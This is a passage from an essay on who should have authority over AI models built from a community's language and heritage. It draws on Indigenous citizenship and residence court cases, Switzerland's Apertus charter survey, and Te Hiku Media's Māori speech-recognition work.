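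In 2007 more than three-quarters of Cherokee voters backed a constitutional amendment requiring citizens to have Indian ancestry by blood. A federal court ruled in 2017 that the Cherokee Nation's 1866 treaty gave Freedmen's descendants the same right to citizenship as native Cherokees. The Nation could still define itself as it liked, but it had to treat the two groups equally. In 2021 the Cherokee Nation's own Supreme Court struck the words "by blood" from the constitution. In July 2025 the Muscogee Nation's Supreme Court likewise ruled that the Muscogee treaty of 1866 entitles Freedmen's descendants to citizenship and that the blood requirement in the Muscogee constitution of 1979 is invalid.

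The economist Joseph Schumpeter would have seen nothing undemocratic in the Cherokee vote. According to Song, he thought that every people must define itself, and that outsiders may dislike its criteria but can't call them undemocratic. Dahl replied that the American South was plainly undemocratic towards the Black people it excluded. Article 33 is meant to stop states from deciding who is Indigenous, so although it may sound like Schumpeter's position, it doesn't require that a people be free to break its own promises. The 2021 and 2025 rulings are easier to reconcile with self-determination than the Finnish ones because each nation's own court applied a treaty that the nation had signed.

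A committee that uses the people's membership roll as its list of voters also inherits the disputes over who belongs on it. It could reduce this problem by using the roll for most decisions and admitting other voters for particular ones. For example, Freedmen's descendants could vote on decisions about recordings that include their grandparents. The committee should choose these exceptions before anyone knows how the added voters are likely to vote.

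### Who speaks for the people

Even when no one disputes who belongs to a people, someone has to act on its behalf. A university that wants to license the model needs someone to sign for the people, and members may disagree about who has the authority to sign. Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples leaves the structure of institutions to the people, but it doesn't settle which institution represents the people when two claim to.

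On 10 September 2025, a group of traditional chiefs of the Northern Cheyenne in Montana issued a declaration removing eight members of the elected tribal council, and a special election produced replacements. The tribal court has since ruled on part of the case, according to *Tribal Courts in Action*, a post on the Indigenous law blog Turtle Talk. Judge Frans Andersson held that the declaration had no legal effect and that the special election could not create a lawful council, since the eight had never lawfully lost their seats. The judge ordered the defendants to hand back the offices and government resources.

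The judge accepted that custom still has political and cultural importance. But under this tribe's constitution, people must exercise its power within tribal law, and the chiefs remain free to seek change by referendum. If a university had signed a licence with the replacement council in the meantime, that licence would have come from a body that never had authority to grant it. The ruling rests on the Northern Cheyenne constitution, and another people might give its chiefs or clan mothers the final word on sacred material. A developer can't assume that the right partner is always the elected council, or always the body that looks most traditional.

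Winning an election also doesn't settle how much leaders must consult their members. The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation (MHA Nation) in North Dakota keeps part of its oil and gas revenue in a People's Fund. Barnett (2026), in *MHA Nation appeals court upholds $250M withdrawal from People's Fund*, reports that the seven-member council voted in August 2024 to move $250 million, 28% of the fund, to a private equity firm that offered a better rate. Two members sued, saying that the agenda was deliberately vague, that the meeting was held away from the usual headquarters and allowed no public comment, and that the council gave them no time to petition for a referendum. About two weeks after the vote, they had just begun to collect signatures when they learned that the money had already been moved.

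The nation's appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs in October 2025. It agreed with the trial court that members had lost no property, because the fund could still make its annual payments wherever the money was. It also upheld the finding that sovereign immunity, which protects a government from lawsuits it hasn't agreed to, allowed the council to invest the money without consulting members. Chairman Mark Fox said the courts had decided correctly. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Steven Kelly, said neither court had fully engaged with the right to a referendum. He decided against going to federal court, where members have seldom been able to pursue such claims since the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. The plaintiffs' remaining option was the tribal elections of November 2026.

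The ruling concerned an investment, so it doesn't follow that a council may do as it likes with clan songs. But the timing would matter even more for a model, because published weights can't be recovered the way money can from a private equity firm, and publishing them takes only an afternoon. A right to a referendum does little good if the leaders can act irreversibly before anyone has gathered a signature. A community could require a waiting period, perhaps ninety days, between deciding to release a model and releasing it.

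### A national model: Switzerland's Apertus

Nation-states have also begun to build models in their own name. The Swiss AI Initiative, in which the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL work with the national supercomputing centre, first released Apertus in September 2025. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, presents Apertus as an alternative to models whose behaviour a few people decide in private. In the talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026) warned that whoever trains a model "decides its values and refusals".

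*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, describes how the project team wrote the Swiss AI Charter and then surveyed Swiss residents about it. The charter's eleven articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. The team recruited 163 respondents through the online platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH. Each respondent read the full text of every article and said how far AI chatbots should follow it. The team reported average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers, and concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

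The survey is only limited evidence that the articles reflect distinctly Swiss values. Residents could approve or reject each of the eleven articles and rank them by importance, but they didn't write any. Most of the articles call for a chatbot to be accurate, polite and harmless, and would probably be popular almost anywhere. The article closest to Swiss political tradition, on collective decision-making, calls for the model to build consensus and prefer local solutions. Respondents ranked it among the less important, well below the use of verified facts.

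The team's account of the survey mentions no tie to Switzerland other than residence. It gives no figures for citizens or language regions, and both could matter. More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals, who can't vote in federal referendums. If the 163 respondents had matched the country's population, about 44 would have been foreign nationals, about 37 would have had French as a main language, and about 13 Italian. The expected number of Romansh speakers would have been slightly below one.

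An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, so that the large German-speaking cities can't simply outvote everyone else. The Apertus team tested what its model knows about Switzerland with at least 200 questions about each of the 26 cantons, in five languages. The model's charter, which names federalism among its sources, could also have been tested canton by canton.

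EPFL showed in November 2025 that a more careful selection was possible, though for a different purpose. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them to balance age, sex, education and politics. Most of the 40 were Swiss nationals. The members asked the government for lasting funds for AI research, including Apertus, but had no part in the charter. Nobody from Zurich or Lugano could have taken part, because all the addresses were in French-speaking Switzerland.

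The charter's influence on the model also depends on choices that few residents would know about. According to *Apertus*, the team used the charter, which the residents had approved, only to train the model's answers on controversial subjects. An AI system made by the Chinese company Alibaba scored each of these answers from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter. For other subjects, the team used an existing reward model.

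In the second version, the charter conflicted directly with other goals. The technical report for *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an extra stage of training in which an AI judge criticizes the model's answers using the charter, and the model learns to answer as it would after reading the criticism. The model followed the charter better when it judged itself than when a newer Alibaba model was the judge, winning 73.2% of comparisons against 67.4%. But self-criticism lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team chose the outside judge. The team also left the whole stage out of the larger of its two models because mathematics performance fell there too, and only later traced that problem to an inconsistent setting. Both choices are reasonable engineering, but they traded adherence to the charter for better mathematics, and the original survey hadn't asked residents how much mathematics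 performance they would give up to have the model follow the charter more closely.

The Swiss claim to govern Apertus has a different basis from an Indigenous people's claim to its stories. The first version wasn't built specifically from Swiss heritage, since the team collected 6.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of Swiss text, including court decisions and parliamentary debates, but kept them out of the main training to make the model as neutral as possible. The better argument for the Swiss claim is that public institutions built the model and public bodies depend on it. The Canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, according to EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5* (2026). That argument favours residents at least as much as citizens, because residents also live under those governments and pay taxes to them.

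The Swiss charter does little for people elsewhere, who may be most of the users. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads in the first year. The licence lets anyone change the model, so the charter governs only the versions the Swiss team publishes.

The team has said it plans to open the charter to a "democratized process" with other institutions, communities and stakeholders. In May 2026 Schlag still said the charter reflected "our current view" of how AI models should behave. Before the wider process can begin, someone will have to decide whether "our" refers to the researchers, the citizens, the residents or everyone with a copy.

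## Speakers of a language

The speakers of a small language seem like the natural constituency for a model that works only in that language. The model learns from what they have said and written, few other people can tell whether its answers are right, and the speakers have to live with any change it makes to how learners talk. The Apertus team could hardly have used language to decide whose values its model should follow, because Switzerland has four national languages.

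Speakers of a language would immediately notice mistakes that everyone else can miss. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026), which the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project wrote with the researcher Aidan Pine, gives two examples. American emergency services sent out garbled disaster information in Alaska Native languages, apparently translated by AI. Online sellers offered vocabulary books full of false information, credited to authors who don't exist. Such errors do the most harm where few fluent speakers are left, because learners have few people to ask.

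Language also seems a fairer test than ancestry, because anyone willing to put in the years can learn the language. Of the two women who taught in the same school for twenty years, the one with no grandmother on the roll would get a vote under a language test.

### Who speaks te reo Māori

In New Zealand, the Māori people and the speakers of their language, te reo Māori, are very different groups. According to the *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* (2025) from Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the government's Māori Language Commission, the 2023 census counted 213,849 people who could talk about a lot of everyday things in te reo. Of these, 182,001 (85%) were Māori and 31,848 were not. The Māori speakers made up 20.5% of all Māori, down from 24.8% in 2001, although their number had grown by more than 50,000.

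The share also depends on who counts as Māori. The 20.5% is for people who identified themselves as ethnically Māori. Stats NZ's *People of Māori descent living in Aotearoa New Zealand* counts by ancestry instead, which gives a larger group of 978,246 people. Among members of iwi (tribes), the share of speakers was 18.6%, according to RNZ's *Concern over low percentage of Māori speaking te reo* (2024).

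Four possible lists of voters for a Māori model would look like this. The figures include children, and 49,617 of the speakers were under 15.

| List | People | Share who speak te reo | Share who are Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 213,849 | 100% | 85% |
| Māori speakers | 182,001 | 100% | 100% |
| All Māori | About 888,000 | 20.5% | 100% |
| All Māori and all other speakers | About 920,000 | 23% | 97% |

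The 85% may not last. In 2024 non-Māori made up 44% of enrolments in tertiary te reo courses (18,380 of about 41,600). The government wants a million New Zealanders to speak at least basic te reo by 2040. Māori would be a majority of that million only if more than half of today's Māori population reached that level. Giving all speakers a vote could therefore eventually put a Māori model under the control of non-Māori. Most of them would be beginners, however, so a stricter test of fluency would delay this.

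Any such test needs a threshold, and small changes in wording move many people across it. In a 2021 survey of public servants, 9.5% said they could speak te reo at least "fairly well" in day-to-day conversation, but only 6.0% said they could talk about a lot of everyday things. Using the first question instead of the second would make the list more than 50% longer.

A higher fluency threshold would mainly remove young people. In Figure.NZ's *People in New Zealand who can speak Te Reo Māori*, 10.2% of people aged 15 to 24 spoke te reo Māori at least fairly well in 2023, but 2.9% spoke it well or very well. Among people aged 65 to 74, the figures were 3.3% and 2.0%. Raising the requirement from "fairly well" to "well" would cut the younger group by 72% and the older group by 39%.

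Some people understand a language without speaking it well. In 2018, 30.4% of Māori aged 15 and over understood te reo at least fairly well, but only 17.9% spoke it that well. A woman who understood everything her grandmother said but always answered in English could catch many of a model's mistakes, yet she would fail a speaking test. All these figures are self-ratings, which would become less reliable once they determined who could vote. An exam would need examiners, and someone would have to decide which dialect they should expect.

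### How Te Hiku Media built its speech recognition

The best-known Māori speech recognition system comes from Te Hiku Media, a non-profit radio station in Kaitaia, near the northern tip of New Zealand. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) profiles the couple who run it. Peter-Lucas Jones, the chief executive, is Māori and from Kaitaia. Keoni Mahelona, the technology lead, is a Native Hawaiian who settled in New Zealand.

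The station belongs collectively to five iwi of the Far North, represented by trustees: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's own account, traces its digital work to a meeting on 30 May 2013, where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions and confirmed the station's purpose. Its mission is to nurture "the Māori language unique to the homelands" of the Far North. Its owners are therefore only some of the iwi whose language is te reo, and its original purpose covered only the Far North's form of the language.

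The local tribes gave Jones permission to digitize the station's archive. In 2016 he began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties. He wanted a transcript beside each interview, but few people knew the language well enough to write one. A computer could transcribe the interviews only after training on many hours of transcribed speech, which the same few people would have had to produce.

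The team got around this by first writing sentences that covered all the sounds of the language, then asking people to read them aloud. This let learners contribute even if they could never have transcribed an elder's speech. Te Hiku contacted every Māori community group it could find, including performing arts troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. People were already contributing when a regional newspaper covered the project in February 2018 (Collins, 2018, *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori*).

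Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the first version was 86% accurate. By 2024, Jones put accuracy at 92%, higher than that of the big technology companies' tools, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024).

The contest collected speech well, but it gave people very unequal influence over the model. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases, fifty times the average. This matters only if she speaks differently from most other speakers, for example because her region has its own pronunciation.

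### On what ground Te Hiku acts for a wider language

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in 2022. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that OpenAI trained it on 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what the contest produced. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes Te Hiku's team asking where the data came from, who gave access to it, and who gave OpenAI the right to build on it.

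Te Hiku can answer these questions for its own recordings. It promised contributors that it would act as *kaitiaki* (guardian) and that they would still own their audio. Under its licence, other organizations get access to the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what contributors agreed to and pass any benefits back to Māori. When the Pulitzer Center article appeared, nobody but Te Hiku had used the licence, and it was unclear whether a court would enforce it.

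For recordings from elsewhere, Te Hiku has relied on agreements with the organizations that hold them. In December 2023 it signed a plan with RNZ, the public broadcaster, to train its tools on old radio programmes. The national sound archive, Ngā Taonga, then held an online meeting and spoke directly with people and iwi. Afterwards, the three organizations agreed on four conditions:

- Nobody may make money from access to the recordings.
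- RNZ supplies only material that it has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions.
- Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the material or reuse it in ways the parties haven't agreed to.
- A review will check whether the tools have become better at handling dialects and at transcribing, especially names no longer in use.

This was real consultation, but the organizations made the agreement, and the other iwi did not vote on it. In its account, Te Hiku reassures people in the Far North that members of other iwi will not control their knowledge. An iwi at the other end of the country could reasonably want the same assurance about a model in Kaitaia.

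Jones told Context that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori." He also said that the communities the data came from should decide how it is used. Those communities, including the contributors and the recorded elders, are a different group from the nearly 900,000 Māori. They have given Te Hiku good authority to refuse access to its archive, and it has turned down several companies. But the decision about Siri belongs to Māori as a whole, and nobody has asked them.

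A group needs less authority to refuse such an offer than to accept it. If Te Hiku refuses Apple, other iwi can still make their own arrangements, but if it accepts, one version of Māori may end up on every iPhone in the country. However, refusal can limit a tool's reach. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a tool on a website is not the same as one on everybody's phone. Jones expects Te Hiku will eventually have to work with large companies.

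Duolingo and other companies sought language data from Māori speakers. Jones objected that sharing the data would let "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths" sell the language back to Māori. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, July 2026) reported that Google had worked with the Māori Language Commission on the pronunciation of place names. A company that wants Māori approval can therefore choose whichever is most willing among individual speakers, a tribal broadcaster and a state body.

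Māori also differ in how they describe the language's relation to the rest of the country. Rawiri Wright, a Māori educator, told RNZ that his main concern was for Māori, who have te reo as a "birthright". An article about the 2026 Māori Language Week is headlined *Te Reo Māori Belongs to Aotearoa* (Tukaki, 2026), using the Māori name for New Zealand, and the Commission's message was that the week is for the whole country. Wright could accept inviting the whole country to celebrate the language without accepting that the whole country should control it, but a developer looking for permission might easily confuse the two.

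### Dialects and the standard form

Textbooks often teach a single standard Māori, but each iwi has its own accent, idioms and local history. Te Hiku and two other Northland stations run a joint news service to promote the northern form, according to the Northern Advocate.

Speech recognition can accommodate many dialects, because a system trained on both northern and southern speakers can learn to recognize both. The RNZ agreement was meant to extend Te Hiku's tools to more dialects. Disputes are more likely over what a model produces. A synthetic voice has to have some accent, and a spelling checker that accepts only one form marks the others as errors. Ngāi Tahu, the main iwi of the South Island, often use *k* where other iwi use *ng*, so the country's highest mountain is Aoraki in one dialect and Aorangi in another. If a model "corrects" Aoraki to Aorangi, southern children may conclude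 that their grandparents spoke badly.

If Māori speakers voted on the standard form of their language, those in the South Island would be outvoted. BERL (2025), a research firm, counts 18,519 conversational speakers among South Islanders of Māori descent, or 10% of Māori there. Nearly a fifth of people of Māori descent live in the South Island, but only about a tenth of Māori speakers do. A vote would give the least influence to the regions that lost most of their speakers, and could speed up the loss of their dialects.

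The best remedy is to avoid a single standard wherever the software can support more than one. A spelling checker can accept both spellings, and a user can choose a voice. Where the community can afford only one voice, it could give each dialect group an equal number of seats on the panel that chooses, or a veto over features that would mark the group's own speech as wrong.

### Ten questions for AI developers

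Duolingo found willing speakers, but someone can speak a language perfectly without having the authority to give it away, and no fluency test can solve that problem. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation that helps First Nations in British Columbia revive their languages, addresses this in a document it published with its partners. The document's June 2026 version includes ten questions to ask technology companies. Mahelona is one of the contributors.

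| Subject | What the company should explain |
|---|---|
| 1. Intent and consent | How it gets free, prior and informed consent before building a model, and what it commits to afterwards |
| 2. Data sources | Where the data came from, and how it gets consent from both the copyright holders and the community |
| 3. Consultation | Its policies on collecting data and publishing models, given that Meta released speech models without consulting speakers |
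| 4. Principles | How its policies fit OCAP, CARE and FAIR (a set of principles for making research data reusable) |
| 5. Engagement | Whether it builds lasting relationships or consults project by project |
| 6. Performance | Whether qualified speakers test the model, and how it verifies their "mandate and authority" |
| 7. Risk | Who helps decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks |
| 8. Harm | How it keeps poor models from release and responds to objections |
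| 9. Benefits | Whether it pays communities adequately and shares the gains fairly |
| 10. Track record | What it has done for Indigenous languages, and why it wants to build the model |

The sixth question is the most useful for deciding who belongs on the list, because it separates skill from authority. A company could hire five excellent speakers, score well on accuracy and still have no permission from anyone. The document also asks companies not to release models or data openly without consent from "a community language authority". Where one nation speaks the language and has a government, that government can name the authority. But Cree has speakers in dozens of First Nations, and none of those nations can consent for the others.

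Each nation could consent only to the use of its own recordings. This respects each nation's control over its data, but if a model is trained on recordings from three nations, people in all the others will still use it. Alternatively, a joint body could cover the whole language. New Zealand's Te Mātāwai, which works to revive te reo on behalf of iwi and Māori, is close to this. According to its page *The Board*, groups of iwi choose seven of the thirteen members, Māori language organizations are represented by four, and the Minister for Māori Development appoints two. The iwi can therefore win any vote if they agree, but people with language expertise also have seats. A similar board for Cree would be harder to set up, because no single province's government covers all the nations involved, and some of them might not want a joint board at all.

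### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is to let only fluent speakers vote. They know what they are voting on and have worked to keep the language alive. But this rule excludes people who are not fluent because their language was suppressed. An 1867 law made English the only language for teaching Māori children, and schools went on to shame and beat pupils for speaking their own. The share of Māori who spoke te reo later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Under a fluency rule, a non-fluent man whose grandmother stopped speaking Māori because of those beatings could not vote on how recordings of her voice are used, but a fluent newcomer could. He could learn the language, but the committee may publish the model long before he becomes fluent.

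Adding heritage members, who belong to the people but do not speak the language, would correct this. But in the Māori case, about 77% of the combined list would be non-speakers. They could decide how the language should be spoken without being able to read the sentences in dispute. They might prefer a simplified standard because it is easier to learn, even though the elders would find it wrong. In the invented vote on traditional stories, the proposal gets 43,500 of 75,000 votes (58%) from the combined list of all speakers and all enrolled members, even though 60% of enrolled speakers oppose it.

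Under a third rule, speakers decide on language quality, such as grammar, pronunciation and whether a new word is acceptable, while the people as a whole decides on cultural content, such as which stories the model may tell and to whom. This leaves each question to those who can best answer it. It also fits Shedlock's view, quoted in The Spinoff, that knowledge changes its meaning unless someone in the community vouches for it. A fluent outsider can check the grammar of a story but has no standing to vouch for its content.

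Many questions are about both language and culture. The RNZ agreement calls for a check on how well the tools transcribe names no longer in use. If two families disagree about an ancestor's name, the choice of spelling may also support one family's account of its descent. Whoever classifies a question can also decide the result. If the invented committee treats retelling the stories as a language question, enrolled speakers vote it down, but if it treats the matter as cultural, enrolled members as a whole approve it.

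Dividing the scope is still the best of the three rules, but the community should agree on how to sort questions before any come up. It could require the consent of both groups for questions that are clearly about both language and culture. The committee would then gain less by labelling a question one way or the other. Requiring two majorities would block some good proposals, including the retelling of the stories, but that seems acceptable for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights.

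## Members who live abroad or away from home

In the invented case, the proposal to let the model retell traditional stories fails if only members at home vote, but passes if members who live away can vote too. Enrolment and fluency don't settle whether members who live away should have a vote. A woman who left for the city at eighteen is still on the roll and may speak the language as well as anyone, but she hasn't been home for eleven years.

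States face the same problem with citizens who have emigrated. Political theorists discuss it under the name of external voting.

### Should emigrants vote?

The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra argued in 2005 that citizens who have settled abroad for good should not have a vote. He relies on a version of the all-subjected principle, which says that people need a vote because they have to obey the laws. Someone who has lived in Chicago for thirty years obeys the laws of Illinois. The same reasoning would give a vote to foreigners who live in a country permanently. The old country's decisions may still affect emigrants who have a house or elderly parents there, but they also affect foreign investors, and few people would give investors a vote for that reason.

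Rainer Bauböck replied in 2007 that where people live now is too narrow a test. He would include "stakeholders", people whose freedom and well-being depend on how the political community fares over their lifetimes. An emigrant grew up under its laws, may need its passport, and may go back to grow old there. On this view a state may let emigrants vote, though justice doesn't always require it. The tie weakens with each generation, and Bauböck would normally leave out people who were born abroad and have never lived in the country.

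David Owen thinks emigrants' claim to a vote depends on the kind of law. In his view, residents are entitled to vote on ordinary legislation, and a state may let emigrants vote on it too but doesn't owe them that. But a few rules apply to citizens wherever they live, such as those on how they can lose their citizenship, pass it to their children or return. Emigrants are as subject to these rules as residents are, so Owen thinks they have a claim to a say in the constitutional decisions behind them.

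### What changes for a model

López-Guerra's argument depends on territory, and a model has none. If the committee stops the model from discussing a topic, a grandson in a distant city loses access to its answers on that topic on the same day as his cousins in the village, so living away no longer shows that the rule doesn't apply to him.

This doesn't give him a vote under López-Guerra's principle, because most users, at home or away, can stop using the model and so aren't subject to its rules. The exceptions are mostly local, such as patients who rely on the model at a clinic without interpreters, or students whose school requires it. The argument still applies to decisions about those uses, and it favours the residents.

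Bauböck's view changes more. In the invented case, 13,000 of the 30,000 members who live away use the model, compared with 6,000 of the 30,000 at home. That is plausible, since a learner in the village can ask an aunt how to say something, while a learner in the city may have only the model. Members who live away therefore have the larger stake if a stake means dependence on the model. But Bauböck meant dependence on the community's future, and in that sense the residents probably have the larger stake, because they live where people still tell the stories to one another.

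His limit on later generations is also awkward here. A granddaughter born in the city has never lived under the people's government, but a model meant to keep the language alive may be largely for people like her. The limit could decide the vote, too. Suppose the absent speakers all grew up at home, and x of the 25,000 absent non-speakers did. If only those people may vote alongside the residents, support is

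(14,000 + 0.7x) / (35,000 + x),

which exceeds one half only when x is above 17,500. If more than 7,500 of the non-speakers were born away, the proposal fails. This assumes that non-speakers born away hold the same opinions as those who left, and the committee would have to check.

Owen's division carries over best. Decisions about which clinic uses the model, or how many hours a week the school uses it, are like ordinary legislation for the people who live there. Rules about who may have an account, who counts as a member and whether to publish the weights apply to members wherever they live. Rules about retelling stories are also of this second kind, since anyone with a connection could ask for the stories, so on this view all 60,000 members should vote on them.

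Residents may object that absent members wouldn't have to live with the result. A member in the city can vote to open the stories to everyone and never meet the storyteller whom the decision insults. This is a good reason to give residents more influence over some matters, but it doesn't show how much more.

### Counting an absent vote as less than one

One compromise is to count absent members' votes at a discount. Members at home cast 11,000 votes in favour out of 30,000, and members away cast 20,500 out of 30,000. If each absent vote counts as w of a vote, support is

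(11,000 + 20,500w) / (30,000 + 30,000w).

For a majority, 11,000 + 20,500w must exceed 15,000 + 15,000w. This simplifies to 5,500w > 4,000, so w has to be more than about 0.73.

Low turnout among absent members has the same effect as giving their votes a low weight. If 60% of members at home vote but only 30% of members away do, the absent members count as if w were 0.5, although every vote has equal weight under the rules. The last column of the table gives the turnout among absent members that would have the same effect as each weight.

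| Weight of an absent vote (w) | Support | Result | Equivalent turnout away, if 60% vote at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7% | Fails | 0% |
| 0.25 | 43.0% | Fails | 15% |
| 0.5 | 47.2% | Fails | 30% |
| 0.73 | 50.03% | Passes | 44% |
| 1 | 52.5% | Passes | 60% |

A committee could give absent members full votes and still get the result residents alone would have chosen, by holding the vote in the village hall and mailing ballots late. Turnout from abroad can be very low. In 2006, when Mexicans could first vote for president from abroad, fewer than 33,000 did so, although millions lived in the United States.

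The equivalence holds only if the absent members who vote think like those who don't. Those who vote may be the ones with the closest ties to home. If every resident votes but only the 5,000 absent members who speak the language do, support is 14,000 out of 35,000, or 40%. If all absent members voted, it would be 52.5%.

Some countries reserve seats in parliament for citizens abroad, which also discounts their votes. If a committee of nine reserved one seat for absent members, they would have one representative for 30,000 people and the residents would have eight, so each absent member would have an eighth of a resident's representation. Absent members would need four of the nine seats to bring the ratio above 0.73. The advantage of seats over a formula is that absent members would have a representative present when the committee words the proposal.

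### Band members off the reserve

Canadian courts have had to decide how a people may treat members who live away from home. The federal Indian Act organizes First Nations into bands with elected councils, and section 77(1) gave the vote only to members who ordinarily lived on the reserve. John Corbiere and other members of the Batchewana band in Ontario challenged this restriction. Barnsley (1999) reports in *Indian Act section contrary to Charter* that Corbiere had been the band's chief from 1966 to 1980 and again for a year in 1994.

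By 1991 about two-thirds of the band's registered members lived off its reserves. One reason was a 1985 law that restored Indian status to women who had lost it by marrying men without status. Many of them had left the reserves long before, when the old law gave them little choice.

The Supreme Court ruled for Corbiere on 20 May 1999, relying on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the bill of rights in the country's constitution. The Charter forbids discrimination on listed grounds, such as race and sex, and on similar grounds that people cannot change or can change only through unacceptable sacrifice. Residence isn't normally one of these. Someone who moves from Toronto to Vancouver loses the vote in Toronto's city elections, and this is generally accepted. But the Court held that living on or off a reserve is central to a band member's identity, and that many members had no real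 choice about where they lived. It called this ground "Aboriginality-residence" and found that the ban treated members who lived away as less worthy members of their own band.

The government could not justify completely excluding members off the reserve from voting. Band councils decide local matters, but they also control money and land that belong to all members. In separate reasons, Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé suggested that members off the reserve could have special seats, or that local matters could have different voting rules from matters affecting the whole band. Having different rules is close to Owen's division, and it would also work for governing a model. If a band owns a collection of recordings, members in the city have as good a claim to vote on licensing it as members on the reserve, but only local members might vote on which classroom gets the first computers.

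The ruling didn't let anyone vote immediately, because the Court suspended it for 18 months so that the government and First Nations could write new rules, according to AMMSA, an archive of Indigenous news. Five days after the judgment, three women who lived off the Abegweit reserve in Prince Edward Island tried to vote in a band election, and the authorities charged them with obstruction. Lawyers from the case suggested that inaccurate reporting had misled the women, according to *Corbiere decision making waves* (Barnsley, 1999).

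The Federal Court later applied the same reasoning to a man living in Vancouver. It found that the band had "no legitimate interest" in expecting him to move in order to vote, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Off-Reserve Indians Allowed to Participate in Band Council Elections*.

*Corbiere* left open whether excluding members who live off the reserve could be an Aboriginal right. A regional council of First Nations had told the Court that it was, and that the Charter could not override it, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Corbiere v Canada* (2009). The Court did not accept this as a reason to save the rule, but Parliament had written that rule. The Centre for First Nations Governance's *Corbiere v. Canada (Minister of Indian and Northern Affairs)* notes a hint in the judgment that if a nation could prove an Aboriginal right to choose its own leaders,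 that right would prevail over the Act's election rules.

### A nation's own residence rule

Twenty-five years later, the Court considered a residency rule that the Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation had written for itself. The nation governs itself in the Yukon under agreements it signed in 1993. Its constitution requires the chief and councillors to live on its land, in the village of Old Crow, or move there within 14 days of their election. Cindy Dickson, a citizen of the nation, wanted to stand for the council but lived in Whitehorse, about 800 kilometres to the south. She said she couldn't move, largely because her son needed medical care that wasn't available in Old Crow.

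In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), six of the seven judges held that the Charter applied to the nation, mainly because it is a government by nature. It has elected leaders, raises taxes and enforces laws. The dispute then turned on section 25, which says that Charter rights must not take away from the Aboriginal, treaty "or other rights or freedoms" of Aboriginal peoples. Four judges set out a test in four steps:

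1. The person complaining must show that the rule appears to breach an individual Charter right. Dickson did so, because the rule disadvantaged her for living away, and people who live away have long been at a disadvantage.
2. The nation must show that it is exercising a right that section 25 covers. If this is one of the "other" rights, it must protect "Indigenous difference", meaning interests connected to a people's distinct culture, its prior occupation of the land, its prior sovereignty or its part in treaty-making. Setting the criteria for its own leaders qualified, because living in Old Crow keeps leaders connected to the land.
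3. The nation must show that the two rights are in real and irreconcilable conflict. The judges thought a councillor in Whitehorse would weaken the connection to the land in more than an incidental way.
4. The court must check for limits on the collective right, such as the guarantee of equality between men and women. None was relevant.

The collective right therefore acted as a shield, so the Vuntut Gwitchin never had to justify breaching a Charter right. A government normally has to do this, for example by showing that it has restricted the right as little as possible.

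Justices Sheilah Martin and Michelle O'Bonsawin would have struck down the residency rule. They thought section 25 protects only rights that are unique to Indigenous peoples, and many other governments also decide who may sit on their councils. Without that protection, they thought the rule failed because the nation hadn't shown that it had looked for a less restrictive alternative. Dickson had suggested reserving one council seat for a citizen living away. The seventh judge, Malcolm Rowe, thought the Charter didn't apply to the rule, which brought the votes for leaving it in place to five of seven.

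In *The Dissent in Dickson v Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation*, Koshan, Hamilton and Watson Hamilton defend the majority's approach. They object that hardly any right could pass the dissent's test of uniqueness, and that the dissent barely considered why the Vuntut Gwitchin wanted leaders who live in Old Crow. They add that the council job came with a four-year salary and staff housing. These make moving easier for many people, but they don't help someone whose child needs to be near a hospital. Dickson won a seat in 2025, presumably after meeting the residence rule.

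The Federal Court upheld three more residence rules that year. One applicant lived only 12 kilometres from the reserve, and another had recently served on the council without living there. This didn't help them, because the court considered how the community understood what made it different, rather than how close each applicant was to it.

*Dickson* is a limited guide to who should govern a model. The rule concerned who could sit on the council, not who could vote for it, and the majority's reasoning relied heavily on the land, whereas a committee that governs a model can meet by video. A nation might still argue that people who choose its stories should live where the stories take place, and the 2025 rulings suggest that courts would take that argument seriously. It would be harder to justify denying 25,000 members any vote on a model they use in the city. If a language society owns the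 model, the Charter probably doesn't bind it, so its absent members would have to rely on the society's own rules.

### Monlam AI, built in exile

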